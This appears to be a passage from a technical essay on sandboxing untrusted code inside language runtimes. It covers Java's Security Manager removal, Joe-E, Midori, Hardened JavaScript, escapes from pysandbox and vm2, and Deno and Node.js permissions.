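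*A Systematic Hardening of Java's Information Hiding* (Holzinger and Bodden, 2021) describes a separate change that made private data harder to reach. The change blocked 84% of the information-hiding attacks in a large sample and slowed programs by less than 2% on average. Because those attacks already existed, the result does not show how well the change would have withstood attackers who knew about it.

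## Why did Java drop the Security Manager, and what replaced it?

Researchers had shown that Oracle could strengthen Java's sandbox with little loss of speed, but Java's maintainers chose to remove it, mainly because few programs used the Security Manager and supporting it complicated the whole library. OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, published the plan in *JEP 411* (2021). *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) then proposed turning the Security Manager off permanently.

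The removal took several releases. Java's maintainers usually deprecate a feature first, which means warning programmers to stop using it.

| Release | Change |
|---|---|
| Java 9 (2017) | Deprecated the programming interface for applets |
| JDK 11 (2018) | Dropped the browser plug-in that ran applets from Oracle's version of Java |
| Java 17 (2021) | Deprecated the Security Manager and showed a warning when anyone turned it on |
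| Java 18 (2022) | Stopped programs from installing a Security Manager unless the user allowed it |
| JDK 24 (2025) | Made the Security Manager impossible to turn on |

### The maintainers' reasons

The Security Manager was originally built to contain applets, which Java no longer ran. It could also limit the damage from flaws in local programs, but OpenJDK says people used it for this "far less in production than many people assume", partly because policies were hard to write.

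Java had no way to grant every permission except one. A developer who wanted only to limit which files the spell-checker plug-in could read still had to list everything else it did that needed permission, such as writing files or opening connections. According to the OpenSearch project, which develops an open-source search server, plug-in developers often complained that they learned which actions needed permission only when Java refused a request at run time.

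Libraries made this harder. If the spell-checker calls a library that records errors in a log file, Java refuses the request because the plug-in lacks permission to write there. The library's author can fix this with `doPrivileged`, but OpenJDK says most developers had little interest in learning such rules. Without that fix, the developer has to let the plug-in write to the log file too, although its own code never does. The easiest solution was often to grant the code every permission, which defeated the purpose of restricting it.

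OpenJDK also says that the permission checks often slowed programs unacceptably, though it gives no measurements. The Security Manager was therefore off by default for programs started from the command line, which gave library authors even less reason to support it.

Java's maintainers had to support the Security Manager whether or not anyone turned it on. Mullan and Buckley count over 1,000 methods in Java's library that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges. Even a method that returned the local time had to raise its privileges, because the library had to read its time-zone database. The maintainers reviewed every change to these methods and designed every new feature with the permission rules in mind.

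The evidence that few people used the Security Manager is weaker than the evidence that it was hard to maintain. OpenJDK gives no survey or usage figures. Mullan and Buckley point out that the warnings in Java 17 caused hardly any discussion, and that Tomcat, Ant and other projects had since dropped support. But those projects already knew that Java planned to remove the feature, so their decisions don't show how many would otherwise have kept supporting it.

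### How much the breaches mattered

Neither proposal bases its case on past sandbox breaches. Mullan and Buckley mention them only when describing the roughly 4,000 tests written for the Security Manager, some of which checked that old exploits no longer worked. The attacks of 2012 and 2013 had come through applets, a route Java had already closed by 2021.

OpenJDK argues that the Security Manager was ineffective against modern threats. It could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software flaw on a 2020 industry list. Many attacks now use malicious data, such as an XML document that makes a program open an unwanted connection, and OpenJDK prefers to fix the code that reads such data. However, a sandbox that doesn't prevent a flaw can still be useful, because it may limit what an attacker can do after exploiting it.

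The breaches and the maintenance burden are connected because a mistake in any of the permission checks could let an attacker in. OpenJDK calls these checks "a significant surface area to keep secure" and warns that permissions could interact in surprising ways. This criticism applies to adding permission checks throughout a large existing library, and doesn't show that every sandbox inside a language runtime must fail.

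### What changed in JDK 24

Java now exits with an error if a user tries to start a program with the Security Manager on. It also refuses any attempt to install one while a program is running. Older libraries often contain code like this:

```
manager = System.getSecurityManager()
if (manager != null) manager.checkPermission(p)
openFile(name)
```

In JDK 24 the first line always returns null, so the library skips the check and opens the file. `doPrivileged` just runs the code it receives. Most old libraries therefore keep working, but without the protection.

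A few libraries call Java's permission checker directly, without first testing whether a Security Manager exists. The checker now always denies permission. Mullan and Buckley considered making it always grant permission, but then a program could have run insecurely without anyone noticing.

JDK 24 also ignores the list of restricted packages. OpenJDK instead protects the library's internals with Java's module system, which groups packages and controls which of them other code can use.

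The remaining classes and methods do almost nothing, but they let old code load. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* says they will be removed in a future release but doesn't specify which one.

### Programs that depended on it

OpenJDK names Elasticsearch, a widely used search server, as one of the few applications that came with its own security policy. Elasticsearch runs plug-ins inside its own process, and early versions also let users supply scripts in languages such as Groovy. Those scripts could do anything Java could, including opening network connections, so Elasticsearch enabled the Security Manager by default, according to Elastic's *Scripting and the Java Security Manager*.

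Elastic's *Breaking changes in 6.2* says Elasticsearch used the Security Manager to sandbox untrusted plug-ins and to limit the effects of exploits in Java, third-party libraries and Elasticsearch itself. Version 6.2 would not run in production if an administrator had granted the permission that allows everything, which other developers used as a shortcut.

OpenSearch had similar needs. In *Finding alternatives to security manager*, Kumar and Perkins (2025) say that the Security Manager limited plug-ins' access to files and network connections and protected the server's core from vulnerable dependencies.

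Other developers objected on OpenJDK's mailing lists. According to Buckley's *JEP proposed to target JDK 24* (2024), Loïc Mathieu wanted a way to run a plug-in inside a block of code that could forbid new processes and limit file access to one folder. Lothar Kimmeringer's application used the Security Manager to control whether code could start other programs. He complained that operating-system controls would make the application depend on one platform, when its developers had chosen Java because it runs on any platform. Bateman replied in *New candidate JEP* (2024) that the answer was to use an agent, a Java program that can rewrite other classes as the runtime loads them.

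Mullan and Buckley say that the maintainers built and evaluated several replacements for intercepting calls to Java's library, but decided that developers' needs were too varied for any single mechanism. The proposal by Mullan and Buckley includes an agent that stops code from shutting down the whole program, but they warn that malicious code has many ways around such interception.

### Elasticsearch's entitlements

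Elasticsearch 9.0 permanently replaced the Security Manager with entitlements, a system built around an agent. Elastic says the two provide a similar level of protection.

When the server starts, the agent changes Java's own library in memory, adding a check to each security-sensitive method. A reply in the forum thread *EntitlementBootstrap failure preventing startup* explains that only an agent can do this. In simplified form, a method that opens a network connection becomes:

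```
function connect(address) {
  caller = findCallingClass(callStack)                     // added
  if (not moduleOf(caller).has("outbound_network"))        // added
    throw "not entitled"                                   // added
  ...                                                      // Java's own code
}
```

Each plug-in comes with a file listing what its modules need. If the spell-checker were an Elasticsearch plug-in, its file might be:

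```
org.example.speller:
  - files:
    - path: "/dictionaries/words.dic"
      mode: read
```

The plug-in could then read its dictionary but not connect to a server. Like every plug-in, it could also read Elasticsearch's configuration folder and use the temporary folder. According to Elastic's *Creating classic plugins*, anyone installing a plug-in interactively sees a warning about its extra entitlements and must confirm them.

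Elastic says it aims to limit the damage from flaws that let an attacker run code on the server, but the protection has gaps. If a plug-in's author hasn't divided it into modules, all its code and libraries share the same entitlements. A plug-in that can load native code may also be able to get around the checks, because native code runs outside Java's rules.

Entitlements also depend on which class makes the call. In Elastic's example, a plug-in uses a separate library to contact a server, and only the library needs the network entitlement. This avoids the problem with the log file, where permissions had to spread from a library to its callers. But it could also let a plug-in without the network entitlement use the network through a library. Java's stack inspection would have refused that request unless the library had called `doPrivileged`. Checking only the calling class resembles the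 caller-sensitive methods behind many of Java's old exploits.

Two early bugs came from misidentifying the caller. The Elasticsearch developer rjernst (2025) fixed one that made certain calls seem to come from Java's own library, so the check allowed them automatically. Another developer, jdconrad (2025), found that scripts could in theory have received the entitlements of Elasticsearch's monitoring agent.

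Writing a complete policy also remained difficult. *LDAP Authentication Broken in Elasticsearch 8.18.0*, by Search Guard, which sells security software for Elasticsearch, describes a release in which some users could not log in. The library that contacted the LDAP directory lacked the network entitlement, so the new check blocked it.

### OpenSearch's two layers

OpenSearch 3.0 came with Java 21, which still had a Security Manager, but OpenSearch's developers replaced it because they knew that later versions of Java would not support it. They also wanted plug-ins to be able to use virtual threads, which are lightweight threads that have no permissions when the Security Manager is on.

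OpenSearch's developers concluded that no single mechanism could do everything the Security Manager had done, so they combined two. One is systemd, the program that starts and manages services on many Linux systems. It limits which requests the OpenSearch process can make to the kernel and which folders it can change. These limits apply to the whole process, so giving one plug-in a permission gives it to all of them.

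The other replacement is an agent that checks each plug-in separately. It intercepts attempts to create, read or write files or open network connections, then examines the call stack to find the code responsible. It uses the same policy files as before, so plug-in developers had little to change.

| | Security Manager | Elasticsearch's entitlements | OpenSearch 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the checks? | In Java's library | In Java's library, added by an agent | Added by an agent, with further limits in Linux |
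| Can different plug-ins have different rights? | Yes | Yes | Yes for files and connections, no for the Linux limits |
| What do the separate plug-in rules cover? | Dozens of permissions | Files, connections, threads, native code and some settings | Files and connections |

The OpenSearch agent does not control some operations that the Security Manager did, such as reflection. The developers left these out because checking everything would have slowed the server and required a lot of repetitive code. They concentrated on files and network access, which they considered the greatest risks.

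### Isolation outside the runtime

Microsoft also stopped supporting a similar design, .NET's Code Access Security, which assigned permissions to code and checked them by walking the call stack. OpenJDK cites that decision as evidence that this kind of access control was "falling out of favor across the industry", but does not discuss Microsoft's reasons, which may have differed from its own.

OpenJDK and Oracle now advise developers to isolate the whole Java runtime with containers, virtual machines or operating-system controls. Mullan and Buckley say these are easier to learn and much more widely used than the Security Manager, and can also stop a program from sending data over the network.

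This advice works best when everything in the process needs the same access. A container around the whole editor couldn't block the spell-checker's network access without blocking the editor's too. To give the plug-in less access than the editor, the developer would have to run it in a separate process and send it the text to check. OpenSearch considered moving its plug-ins into separate processes, but called this "a radical change" and kept them in the server's process.

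## Can an existing language be made safe for untrusted code?

Java's maintainers moved isolation outside the runtime, but an editor that calls its spell-checker through an ordinary function still needs protection inside the runtime. An object-capability language such as E provides that protection, but a new language has few libraries and programmers. Several projects have instead tried to make a popular language safe. Some removed the features that break the object-capability rules, while others left the language mostly unchanged and tried to block or intercept dangerous operations.

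### What the language has to give up

Java and JavaScript already stop code from forging references. Four other features can give code authority that nobody passed to it:

| Feature | What the spell-checker could do with it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Global access to files and the network | Open bank.txt by name | Pass in file and network objects instead |
| Shared built-in objects that code can change | Replace the function that every other plug-in uses to search a list | Freeze the built-in objects |
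| Static variables that code can change | Pick up a network object that the editor left in one | Allow only unchangeable values |
| Reflection that opens private fields | Take the real file out of its read-only wrapper | Remove or restrict it |

Any code that can name a class may be able to read its static variables. Making such a variable constant does not stop two plug-ins from exchanging references through it if it refers to a list that any code can change.

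The first row takes the most work, because a standard library contains thousands of classes written for trusted programs. To do this work, called taming, programmers remove or wrap the parts of a library that would give code ambient authority.

### Taming Java's file class

Joe-E is a subset of Java that follows the object-capability rules. Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010), in *Joe-E*, use Java's `File` class to show what taming involves. A `File` object should give access to one file, or to one folder and its contents. Three parts of the class make that difficult:

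| Part of the class | Problem | What Joe-E does |
|---|---|---|
| `new File(name)` | Turns any file name into access to that file | Removes it |
| `getParentFile()` | Lets code climb from one file to the top folder, and so reach every other file | Removes it |
| `new File(folder, name)` | Safe if the caller already holds the folder, but if `folder` is null, Java accepts a path to any file | Replaces it with a wrapper that rejects null |

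Programs need the third constructor to find files inside a folder, so Joe-E could not just remove it. The danger comes from a single special value, which a reviewer could easily miss. A wrapper like this also has to reject names such as `../bank.txt`, which lead back out of the folder.

Someone has to make this kind of decision for every method that untrusted code may call. When David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed the DarpaBrowser, they found that E's list of permitted library methods included several that broke the rules. Mettler and colleagues left out any method they were unsure about, but say they may still have let a dangerous one through. They call the difficulty of taming "a substantial weakness in our approach".

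### The rules that Joe-E enforces

Every Joe-E program is also a Java program, so programmers can use the ordinary compiler and runtime. A checker built into the Eclipse programming environment reads the source code one file at a time and reports violations much like compiler errors. It enforces these rules:

- Code may use only the tamed part of Java's library.
- Code may not define native methods, which run outside Java's rules.
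- Static fields must be constant, and so must everything reachable from them.
- Code may not use reflection to ignore the word `private`.
- Exceptions, the objects that report errors, must be unchangeable and carry no capabilities.
- Classes may not define finalizers, which Java runs before it reclaims an object's memory.
- Code may not catch the most serious errors, such as running out of memory, or use `finally` blocks, which run even after such an error.

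The last three rules close less obvious routes. Suppose the spell-checker calls the editor's bug reporter, which passes its network object to a helper. If the helper throws an exception containing the network object and the bug reporter does not catch it, the spell-checker receives the exception and, with it, the network object. A reviewer who read only the bug reporter's code would see nothing wrong.

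Finalizers let an attacker get hold of an object whose constructor failed. Mettler and colleagues give the example of a class whose constructor accepts only odd numbers. An attacker's subclass passes it an even number, the constructor throws an exception, and the subclass's finalizer stores a reference to the partly built object, which contains zero.

The rule about serious errors protects objects in the middle of a change. A malicious caller could use up memory beforehand so that a deposit fails after reducing one purse's balance but before increasing the other's, then catch the error and carry on with the wrong balances. Joe-E prevents this by letting no code run after such an error.

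The checker reads source code because Java's compiled bytecode can do things that source code cannot. The class loader flaw of 1996 also arose from this difference. But Java's source language has more features than bytecode for the checker to handle correctly. Mettler and colleagues wrote over 300 tests for their checker and libraries.

### What a reviewer could then conclude

These rules let a reviewer establish facts about a program without reading all of it. For example, a log class might have a single public method, which adds text at the end. To confirm that old entries can't be altered in ordinary Java, the reviewer would have to search the whole program for reflection or native code that could change them. In Joe-E, the reviewer only needs to read the few lines of the log class.

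A reviewer can sometimes judge a plug-in without reading any of its code. Mettler and colleagues describe an image decoder that takes an array of bytes and returns a picture. The same approach would suit the spell-checker:

```
interface Checker extends Immutable {
  int[] check(String text, ImmutableArray<String> words);
}
```

`Immutable` makes Joe-E's checker verify that the plug-in's state can never change. The editor passes in only text and words, neither of which carries a capability, and gets back the positions of misspelt words. The plug-in therefore cannot open a file, use the network, or retain anything from one letter when it checks the next. It can still return wrong positions, and it can run forever because Joe-E does not limit computation.

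Types also simplify the mint and its purses. In Java, `private` applies to a class rather than to a single object, so one purse can directly reduce another's balance, and Joe-E's version needs no sealed boxes. It checks that both purses hold the same currency object, and because nobody can extend the purse class, Mallory cannot write a fake purse. It also tests for overflow, since a large enough sum in Java wraps around to a negative number.

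Tyler Close's Waterken server uses this to run mutually untrusted web applications in one Java process. After each request, the server must save either all of an application's changes or none. It finds the changes by following references from the objects the request could reach, which works only if an application cannot hide data in a static variable or write directly to a file. The server consists of about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of ordinary Java.

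Those 4,000 lines still need a full review, because ordinary Java can break Joe-E's guarantees. Most old Java code fails the checker. Mettler and colleagues did not aim to convert it, but they did move an HTML-reading library of more than 10,000 lines to Joe-E. They say the restrictions caused them no serious problems, but they designed the language and already knew how to program with capabilities. They say most programmers would need training.

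### Midori: a system built without ambient authority

Microsoft's experimental operating system Midori avoided much of the difficulty of taming because its developers designed the programming language, libraries and operating system together, so they could leave out ambient authority from the start. According to Duffy, one of the developers, each program came with a manifest listing what it needed, and the system decided which objects to give it at startup as its first capabilities.

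Midori had no global function for reading the clock, so code needed a capability, a `Clock` object, even to get the time of day. If a function had no clock and did no input or output, the same arguments would always give the same result, so the compiler could compute it in advance. A program could also give another program a substitute clock that stopped working after a certain event, much like a caretaker.

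Midori's language banned mutable static variables. Duffy says this ban, which he misses more than almost anything else, made the system far more reliable. Many capabilities worked across process boundaries. For example, the file system ran in a separate process, and calling a method on a file object sent that process a message. Midori could therefore combine fine-grained objects with process isolation.

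Midori's programmers had trouble with the capability style at first. An object that needed fifteen capabilities had an unwieldy constructor, and programmers tended to let large bundles of capabilities accumulate. Bundles make code shorter, but they also give it capabilities it does not need. A program that received a restricted view of an object could also convert the reference back to a more powerful type, so Midori severely limited such conversions.

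The developers set up a few honeypots, systems meant to attract attackers, and as far as they know nobody broke in. This is weak evidence of security, because there were only a few honeypots and they ran an obscure operating system. Duffy says the developers never had a chance to prove the design at scale and did little work on how ordinary users would grant access.

### From Caja to Hardened JavaScript

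JavaScript lets almost any code change the built-in objects that all other code uses. Programs called shims depend on this to add new features to old browsers. A hostile plug-in could also replace the method that searches arrays, and then read every array the editor searched.

Google's Caja project rewrote untrusted code before it ran. A web page could include a stranger's program after Caja had translated it into Cajita, the object-capability subset that Maffeis and colleagues later analysed. Researchers kept finding flaws in Caja's implementation. Google archived the project in early 2021, citing known vulnerabilities and a lack of maintenance.

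Secure ECMAScript, or SES, grew out of the same work. ECMAScript is JavaScript's official name. SES changes the environment in which untrusted code runs, so its users need not translate each program into a different language. Its developers now call the approach Hardened JavaScript. In simplified form, an editor would use it like this:

```
lockdown()

dictionary  = harden({ has: word => words.includes(word) })
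compartment = new Compartment({ globals: { dictionary } })

checker  = compartment.evaluate(checkerCode)
mistakes = checker(letterText)
```

**`lockdown`** comes first and freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, such as array methods, so no code can replace the array search afterwards. The editor has to call it before running any untrusted code, which could otherwise alter those objects first. According to Hardened JavaScript's documentation, `lockdown` leaves powerful objects in the original global scope, so the editor itself can still use the network.

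Lockdown must also tame JavaScript's function constructor, which turns text into a program that can see the global scope, as Conffab's *Hardened JavaScript* explains. Functions normally have a link to this constructor. Without taming, the spell-checker could follow that link from a harmless function and run code with the editor's access.

**`harden`** freezes an object and everything reachable through its properties, which protects the object when the editor shares it. If the editor gave several plug-ins the same unfrozen dictionary, one of them could replace its `has` method with a function that recorded every word the others looked up. Socket's *Secure ECMAScript (SES)* notes that hardening does not stop a method from changing hidden data. A hardened counter's methods can still change its count, so sharing the counter between two plug-ins may give them a way to communicate.

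**`Compartment`** creates a separate global scope for the untrusted code. In the example, that scope contains the frozen built-in objects and `dictionary`, but not the browser's network function or the editor's variables. Compartments share built-in objects, so the editor and plug-in can pass ordinary objects to each other without copying them. A plug-in that never finishes running can still make the editor unresponsive.

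According to Endo, a platform built on Hardened JavaScript, most libraries written for Node.js run unmodified because they rarely alter global or built-in objects. Shims are the exception because their purpose is to alter those objects.

### A compartment for each package

An application with hundreds of packages needs some way to decide what goes into each compartment. LavaMoat, a set of tools for defending JavaScript projects against supply-chain attacks, combines Hardened JavaScript with a policy that the developer can edit. Part of a policy might look like this:

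```
"speller": {
  "builtin":  { "fs.readFileSync": true },
  "packages": { "word-splitter": true }
}
```

LavaMoat gives the `speller` package the file-reading function and one other package, but no network function, because the policy lists none. The `word-splitter` package has its own entry and does not inherit the speller's access to files. If an attacker published a malicious version of `word-splitter`, it would start without access to files or the network, even though it ran in the same process as the speller.

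This is coarser than passing the spell-checker two read-only files, because the policy grants it a function that can read any file the process can read, including bank.txt. The spell-checker could also pass that function to `word-splitter`, since packages can exchange references. LavaMoat can generate a policy from the packages' code, but the developer still has to notice when a new release requires more access than it should.

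The best-known users handle digital money. The developers of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, created LavaMoat, and Agoric builds its software on Hardened JavaScript. Both have good reason to accept some inconvenience, because a single malicious package could empty customers' accounts.

Lockdown, harden and Compartment are not part of standard JavaScript. LavaMoat describes Hardened JavaScript as a proposal on the standards track, and for now programmers load the features from a library called `ses`. TC39, the committee that standardizes the language, has a proposal for compartments. XS, a JavaScript engine for small devices, provides its own version, but its Compartment does not yet take the same form as the one in SES.

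Hardened JavaScript has had security flaws too. OSV's *CVE-2025-32792* records one that affected many versions of SES and Endo's packages. Code in a compartment could read certain variables that the surrounding web page had declared at the top level of its scripts. The severity depended on what those variables contained, and leaking a private key, for example, would have been serious.

### Python's restricted mode

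Python's standard library included a sandbox for years. Python's *Restricted Execution* describes its two modules, `rexec` and `Bastion`. Trusted code used `rexec` to create what the documentation calls a "padded cell" and to set which functions the code inside could use. For example, it could replace the normal `open` with a version that could not write files. `Bastion` restricted access to individual objects. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used the modules to run applets.

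The untrusted code still ran in ordinary Python, where objects have many links to one another. Python therefore hid some of those links in restricted mode, including the one from a function to its module's global variables. This required Python's developers to know about every such link.

Python 2.2 then brought the language's built-in types and programmer-defined classes together in one system of "new-style" classes. The change was made for reasons unrelated to the `rexec` sandbox, but it opened routes that the sandbox did not block. In January 2003 Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, changed `rexec` so that it refused to run. He wrote in *python/dist/src/Lib rexec.py,1.46,1.47* (gvanrossum, 2003) that the module "is not safe since the new-style classes". He explained in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+* that a repair would have meant reconsidering the security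 of everything in the new class system, and that nobody had volunteered.

### Why Stinner gave up on pysandbox

Victor Stinner tried again a few years later. A developer called Tav had written a small Python sandbox and challenged others to break it, which they quickly did. Stinner thought the idea was worth pursuing and added more protections. He released his version, pysandbox, in June 2010 and used it for a chat program that let members of a French Python channel run code, which most of them used to look for holes in the sandbox.

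In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) describes the flaws found in pysandbox. Three months after its release, someone found a way to alter Python's table of built-in functions from inside the sandbox. Stinner blocked the operations involved, but someone then found another way to alter the table. More flaws appeared seven months later. In 2013, participants in a security challenge found two in less than a day.

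One of these used an error report. When Python code fails, the report contains links to the function calls that were in progress, including calls in trusted code outside the sandbox. Untrusted code could follow these links to the trusted code's global variables.

The other flaw convinced Stinner that the design could not work. He had blocked the normal ways to open a file, but an attacker could still read files through Python's compiler, which displays the offending line when it finds a mistake in a program. Stinner had no reason to think of the compiler as a way to read files, and he did not think it acceptable to remove such a useful error message.

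Stinner gave two broader reasons for abandoning the project. First, its security depended on the whole Python runtime, where one bug anywhere could be enough for an escape. Two of the runtime's directories alone contained more than 126,000 lines of C. Second, the protections had made the sandbox nearly useless. Code inside it could not delete an entry from a dictionary (Python's table of names and values), and trusted code could not pass it arbitrary objects. He concluded that developers should put the whole Python process inside an external sandbox.

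Python also lacked some of the tools that make Hardened JavaScript possible. In a later message, Stinner says that he had hoped to add pysandbox to Python itself, starting with a dictionary that code could not change. Python's developers rejected that proposal. JavaScript already had a standard way to freeze objects.

PyPy, another implementation of Python, takes a different approach by running untrusted code in a separate process that cannot perform input or output itself. This inner process sends each request to a trusted outer process, which can allow, refuse or reinterpret it. An attacker who takes full control of the inner process still has to ask the outer one for a file. Nick Coghlan, a Python core developer, went further in his reply to Stinner, *The pysandbox project is broken* (Coghlan, 2013). He pointed to Java's many vulnerabilities and said that operating-system mechanisms such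 as Linux containers were the only ones he trusted even slightly.

### vm2's repeated escapes

The JavaScript library vm2 runs untrusted code in the same Node.js process as the host application. It gives that code a separate set of built-in objects and puts a proxy, an object that intercepts every operation, between the sandbox and the host, which resembles a membrane. To be secure, vm2 has to catch every object that crosses in either direction, including those that JavaScript creates by itself.

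Researchers have repeatedly found objects that it missed. The Hacker News' *Critical vm2 Node.js Flaw Allows Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists seven earlier escapes from 2022 and 2023. vm2's maintainer, Patrik Simek, ended the project in July 2023. His farewell letter, preserved in a copy of the project, says that Node.js had become too complex and that he faced "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible". npm's *vm2* page then warned developers not to use the library in production and recommended isolated-vm, which gives untrusted code a separate memory heap.

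Simek revived vm2 in October 2025 with a series of changes titled "Resurrection", according to heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*. The next critical flaw, which became public in January 2026, involved promises, which are objects that represent results not yet available. JavaScript's asynchronous functions returned the host's kind of promise, but vm2 had fully secured only the sandbox's kind.

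In May, The Hacker News' *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) reported a dozen more critical flaws, three with the maximum severity score of 10.0. Some involved error objects or promises, and one got around the fix for a flaw from 2023. Another let code bypass vm2's list of permitted modules and load the one that starts other programs. The patches arrived over several releases, and versions that fixed some of the flaws still contained others.

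A later flaw, also scored 10.0, arose from default settings and an example in vm2's own instructions. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* reports that the company's researchers found the flaw with automated AI tools. Version 3.11.7 blocked the reported attack, but some broad settings remained risky. GitLab advises against using vm2 for truly untrusted code and recommends containers or separate processes.

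vm2's instructions now contain a similar warning. They say that people will probably find new escapes and that the library should not be an application's only defence. They still consider it suitable for plug-ins from authors whom the application's owner has vetted, if other security measures are in place.

### Why one leaked object can be enough

Most of these escapes have a common cause. The untrusted code gets hold of one object from the trusted environment and follows its links to something powerful:

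```
pysandbox:   error report ───> trusted function call ───> global variables
vm2:         host object  ───> host's built-ins      ───> operating system
```

GCVE's *CVE-2026-43997* describes a flaw that lets code obtain the host's basic `Object`, which it can then use to escape the sandbox in various ways. In vm2 and pysandbox, the trusted environment still has all its ambient authority, so even a harmless-looking object can give untrusted code access to all of it.

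Hardened JavaScript reduces this risk because code inside and outside a compartment shares the same tamed built-in objects. The plug-in already has the same array methods as the editor, and following their links leads only to other frozen objects. Joe-E removes powerful objects from the global scope. In both designs, a leaked network object would still give the plug-in network access, but an ordinary list would give it no new power unless the list contained a powerful object.

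Some failures come from overlooked ambient authority rather than a leaked object. Stinner missed the Python compiler's ability to read files, and someone taming a library for a capability language could make the same mistake. If Joe-E's designers had left `getParentFile()` available, a plug-in given one file could have reached every file.

### Better designs or fewer attackers?

Perhaps Joe-E and Midori look secure only because hardly anyone attacked them. The projects certainly faced very different amounts of testing:

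| Project | How it limits untrusted code | What is known about attacks and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Joe-E | Permits only checked code and tamed library methods | Its designers' tests and reviews |
| Midori | Provides no ambient authority | A few honeypots, no known break-in |
| Hardened JavaScript | Freezes shared objects and controls globals | Use in software that protects money, with some reported flaws |
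| pysandbox | Blocks dangerous features of ordinary Python | Public challenges and repeated escapes |
| vm2 | Intercepts exchanges with an ordinary Node.js environment | Wide use and repeated escapes |

Popularity probably explains part of vm2's record. Snyk, a security company, counted about 1.5 million downloads a week, which gives both attackers and researchers good reason to look for escapes. Joe-E was never used as widely, so the lack of known attacks on it is weak evidence that it is secure.

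But pysandbox was one person's spare-time project, and the 2013 security challenge exposed two flaws in less than a day. It failed because it tried to block each dangerous route in Python, and new ones kept appearing. `rexec` had the same weakness and became unsafe when Python's class system changed. Simek blamed the growing complexity of Node.js when he first gave up on vm2.

Permitting only known features handles such changes better. If a new version of Java adds a method that opens files, Joe-E programs cannot call it until someone adds it to the tamed library. With a list of blocked features, programs could call the new method until someone noticed the danger. vm2's instructions include a warning about the same risk in its settings, where an application that permits all built-in modules will also permit any that Node.js adds later.

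The designs therefore do differ, but the evidence does not show how large an effect this has. Caja and the DarpaBrowser both followed object-capability rules, and reviewers found vulnerabilities in both. Hardened JavaScript is the best current test, because its users protect assets that attackers want and because, like vm2, it sandboxes JavaScript. It has fewer known flaws than vm2, which is encouraging, but researchers may not have examined the two equally closely.

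## What do Deno and Node.js permissions stop, and what gets past them?

LavaMoat can give each package in a JavaScript program its own permissions, but a developer has to maintain a policy for every package. Deno and Node.js use a simpler permission system. When starting a program, the user lists what it may access, and the runtime applies that list to all the program's code, including everything it imports.

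Ryan Dahl, a co-founder of Node.js, released Deno in 2020. *Secure by Default?* (Theobald, 2026) describes Deno as a second attempt after repeated criticism of Node.js's design flaws and security problems. Node.js now has permissions too, but they are off by default.

### Deno's eight permissions

According to Deno's *Security and permissions*, a program starts without access to files, the network, environment variables or other programs. Environment variables are settings that a process receives when it starts, and they often include passwords and access keys. Deno's permissions reference lists eight flags for granting access:

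| Flag | What it allows | What a narrow grant can name |
|---|---|---|
| `--allow-read` | Reading files | A file or folder |
| `--allow-write` | Changing files | A file or folder |
| `--allow-net` | Using the network | A host, with or without a port |
| `--allow-env` | Using environment variables | A variable |
| `--allow-sys` | Reading system information, such as memory size | One type of information |
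| `--allow-run` | Starting other programs | A program |
| `--allow-ffi` | Loading native libraries, which contain compiled machine code | A library file or folder |
| `--allow-import` | Loading code from the web | A host |

A flag without a value grants the whole category, so `--allow-read` alone covers every file the user can read. Matching `--deny` flags make exceptions and override the `--allow` flags.

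When a program running in a terminal needs a permission it lacks, Deno pauses it and prompts the user to allow the request, refuse it, or allow everything in that category. The prompt helps only if the user understands it. Without a terminal, the operation fails.

As a separate program, the spell-checker needs one flag:

```
deno run --allow-read=/home/ana/letter.txt,/editor/words.dic speller.ts
```

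It can now read the letter and the dictionary, but it cannot change either of them, connect to a server or start another program.

The limits are much weaker when the spell-checker is a plug-in. The editor needs Ana's documents and an update server, so she might start it like this:

```
deno run --allow-read=/home/ana --allow-write=/home/ana \
  --allow-net=updates.example editor.ts
```

Everything the editor imports gets the same access:

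| Code | Read and change Ana's files | Contact the update server |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | Yes | Yes |
| Spell-checker plug-in | Yes | Yes |
| Word-splitting package that the plug-in imports | Yes | Yes |

Deno does not allow modules on the same thread to have different permissions. The editor could instead run the plug-in in a worker, a separate thread that can have fewer permissions, and send it the text:

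```
checker = new Worker("speller.ts", { deno: { permissions: "none" } })
checker.postMessage({ text: letterText, words: dictionaryWords })
```

This comes close to the object-capability version of the spell-checker, which also received only what it needed. But the worker gets a copy of the text and cannot call the editor's functions directly. A developer would have to rewrite an ordinary plug-in to work this way.

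A program can also give up permissions while it runs. The editor could read its settings at startup and then drop its access to the settings folder, and its packages would lose access too.

For organizations that want central control, Deno can send every permission request to a separate program called a permission broker. Each request includes the type of permission and usually the resource, such as a file path. It does not identify the module that made it, so the broker cannot allow the editor to open a file while refusing the spell-checker. If Deno loses contact with the broker, it stops the program it is running.

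### Node.js's "seat belt"

The equivalent Node.js command for the separate spell-checker is longer:

```
node --permission \
  --allow-fs-read=/home/ana/letter.txt \
  --allow-fs-read=/editor/words.dic \
  --allow-fs-read=/editor/node_modules/ \
  speller.js
```

The third file flag lets Node.js load the packages that the spell-checker imports. These packages again share all its permissions.

According to Node.js' *Permissions*, the `--permission` flag restricts access to files, the network, other programs, workers, native code and the debugger. Users can grant file access by path, but they can only allow or deny network access as a whole. An editor that contacts one update server would need permission to contact every server. The list does not include environment variables, so a malicious package could still read any access keys stored in them.

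Node.js also has an audit mode, which reports operations that would normally be refused but lets them continue. Developers can use it to find which permissions a program needs. It is less useful for judging whether a package is safe, because malicious code may do nothing during the test. For example, the first three versions of the fake spell-checker on PyPI contained hidden code but never ran it.

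Deno and Node.js make different promises about security. The Node.js developers call their permissions a "seat belt" that stops trusted code from using resources by accident. They say that malicious code can bypass the model, and that Node.js treats any code it is asked to run as trusted. The documentation for version 20 also described permissions for individual modules, which could limit what third-party packages had access to. The current documentation describes only permissions for the whole process.

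Deno's developers intend its permissions to protect the user's machine from harmful code. But they call untrusted code "still scary" and recommend further protections, such as running the code in a worker, adding operating-system restrictions and putting the whole runtime in a virtual machine.

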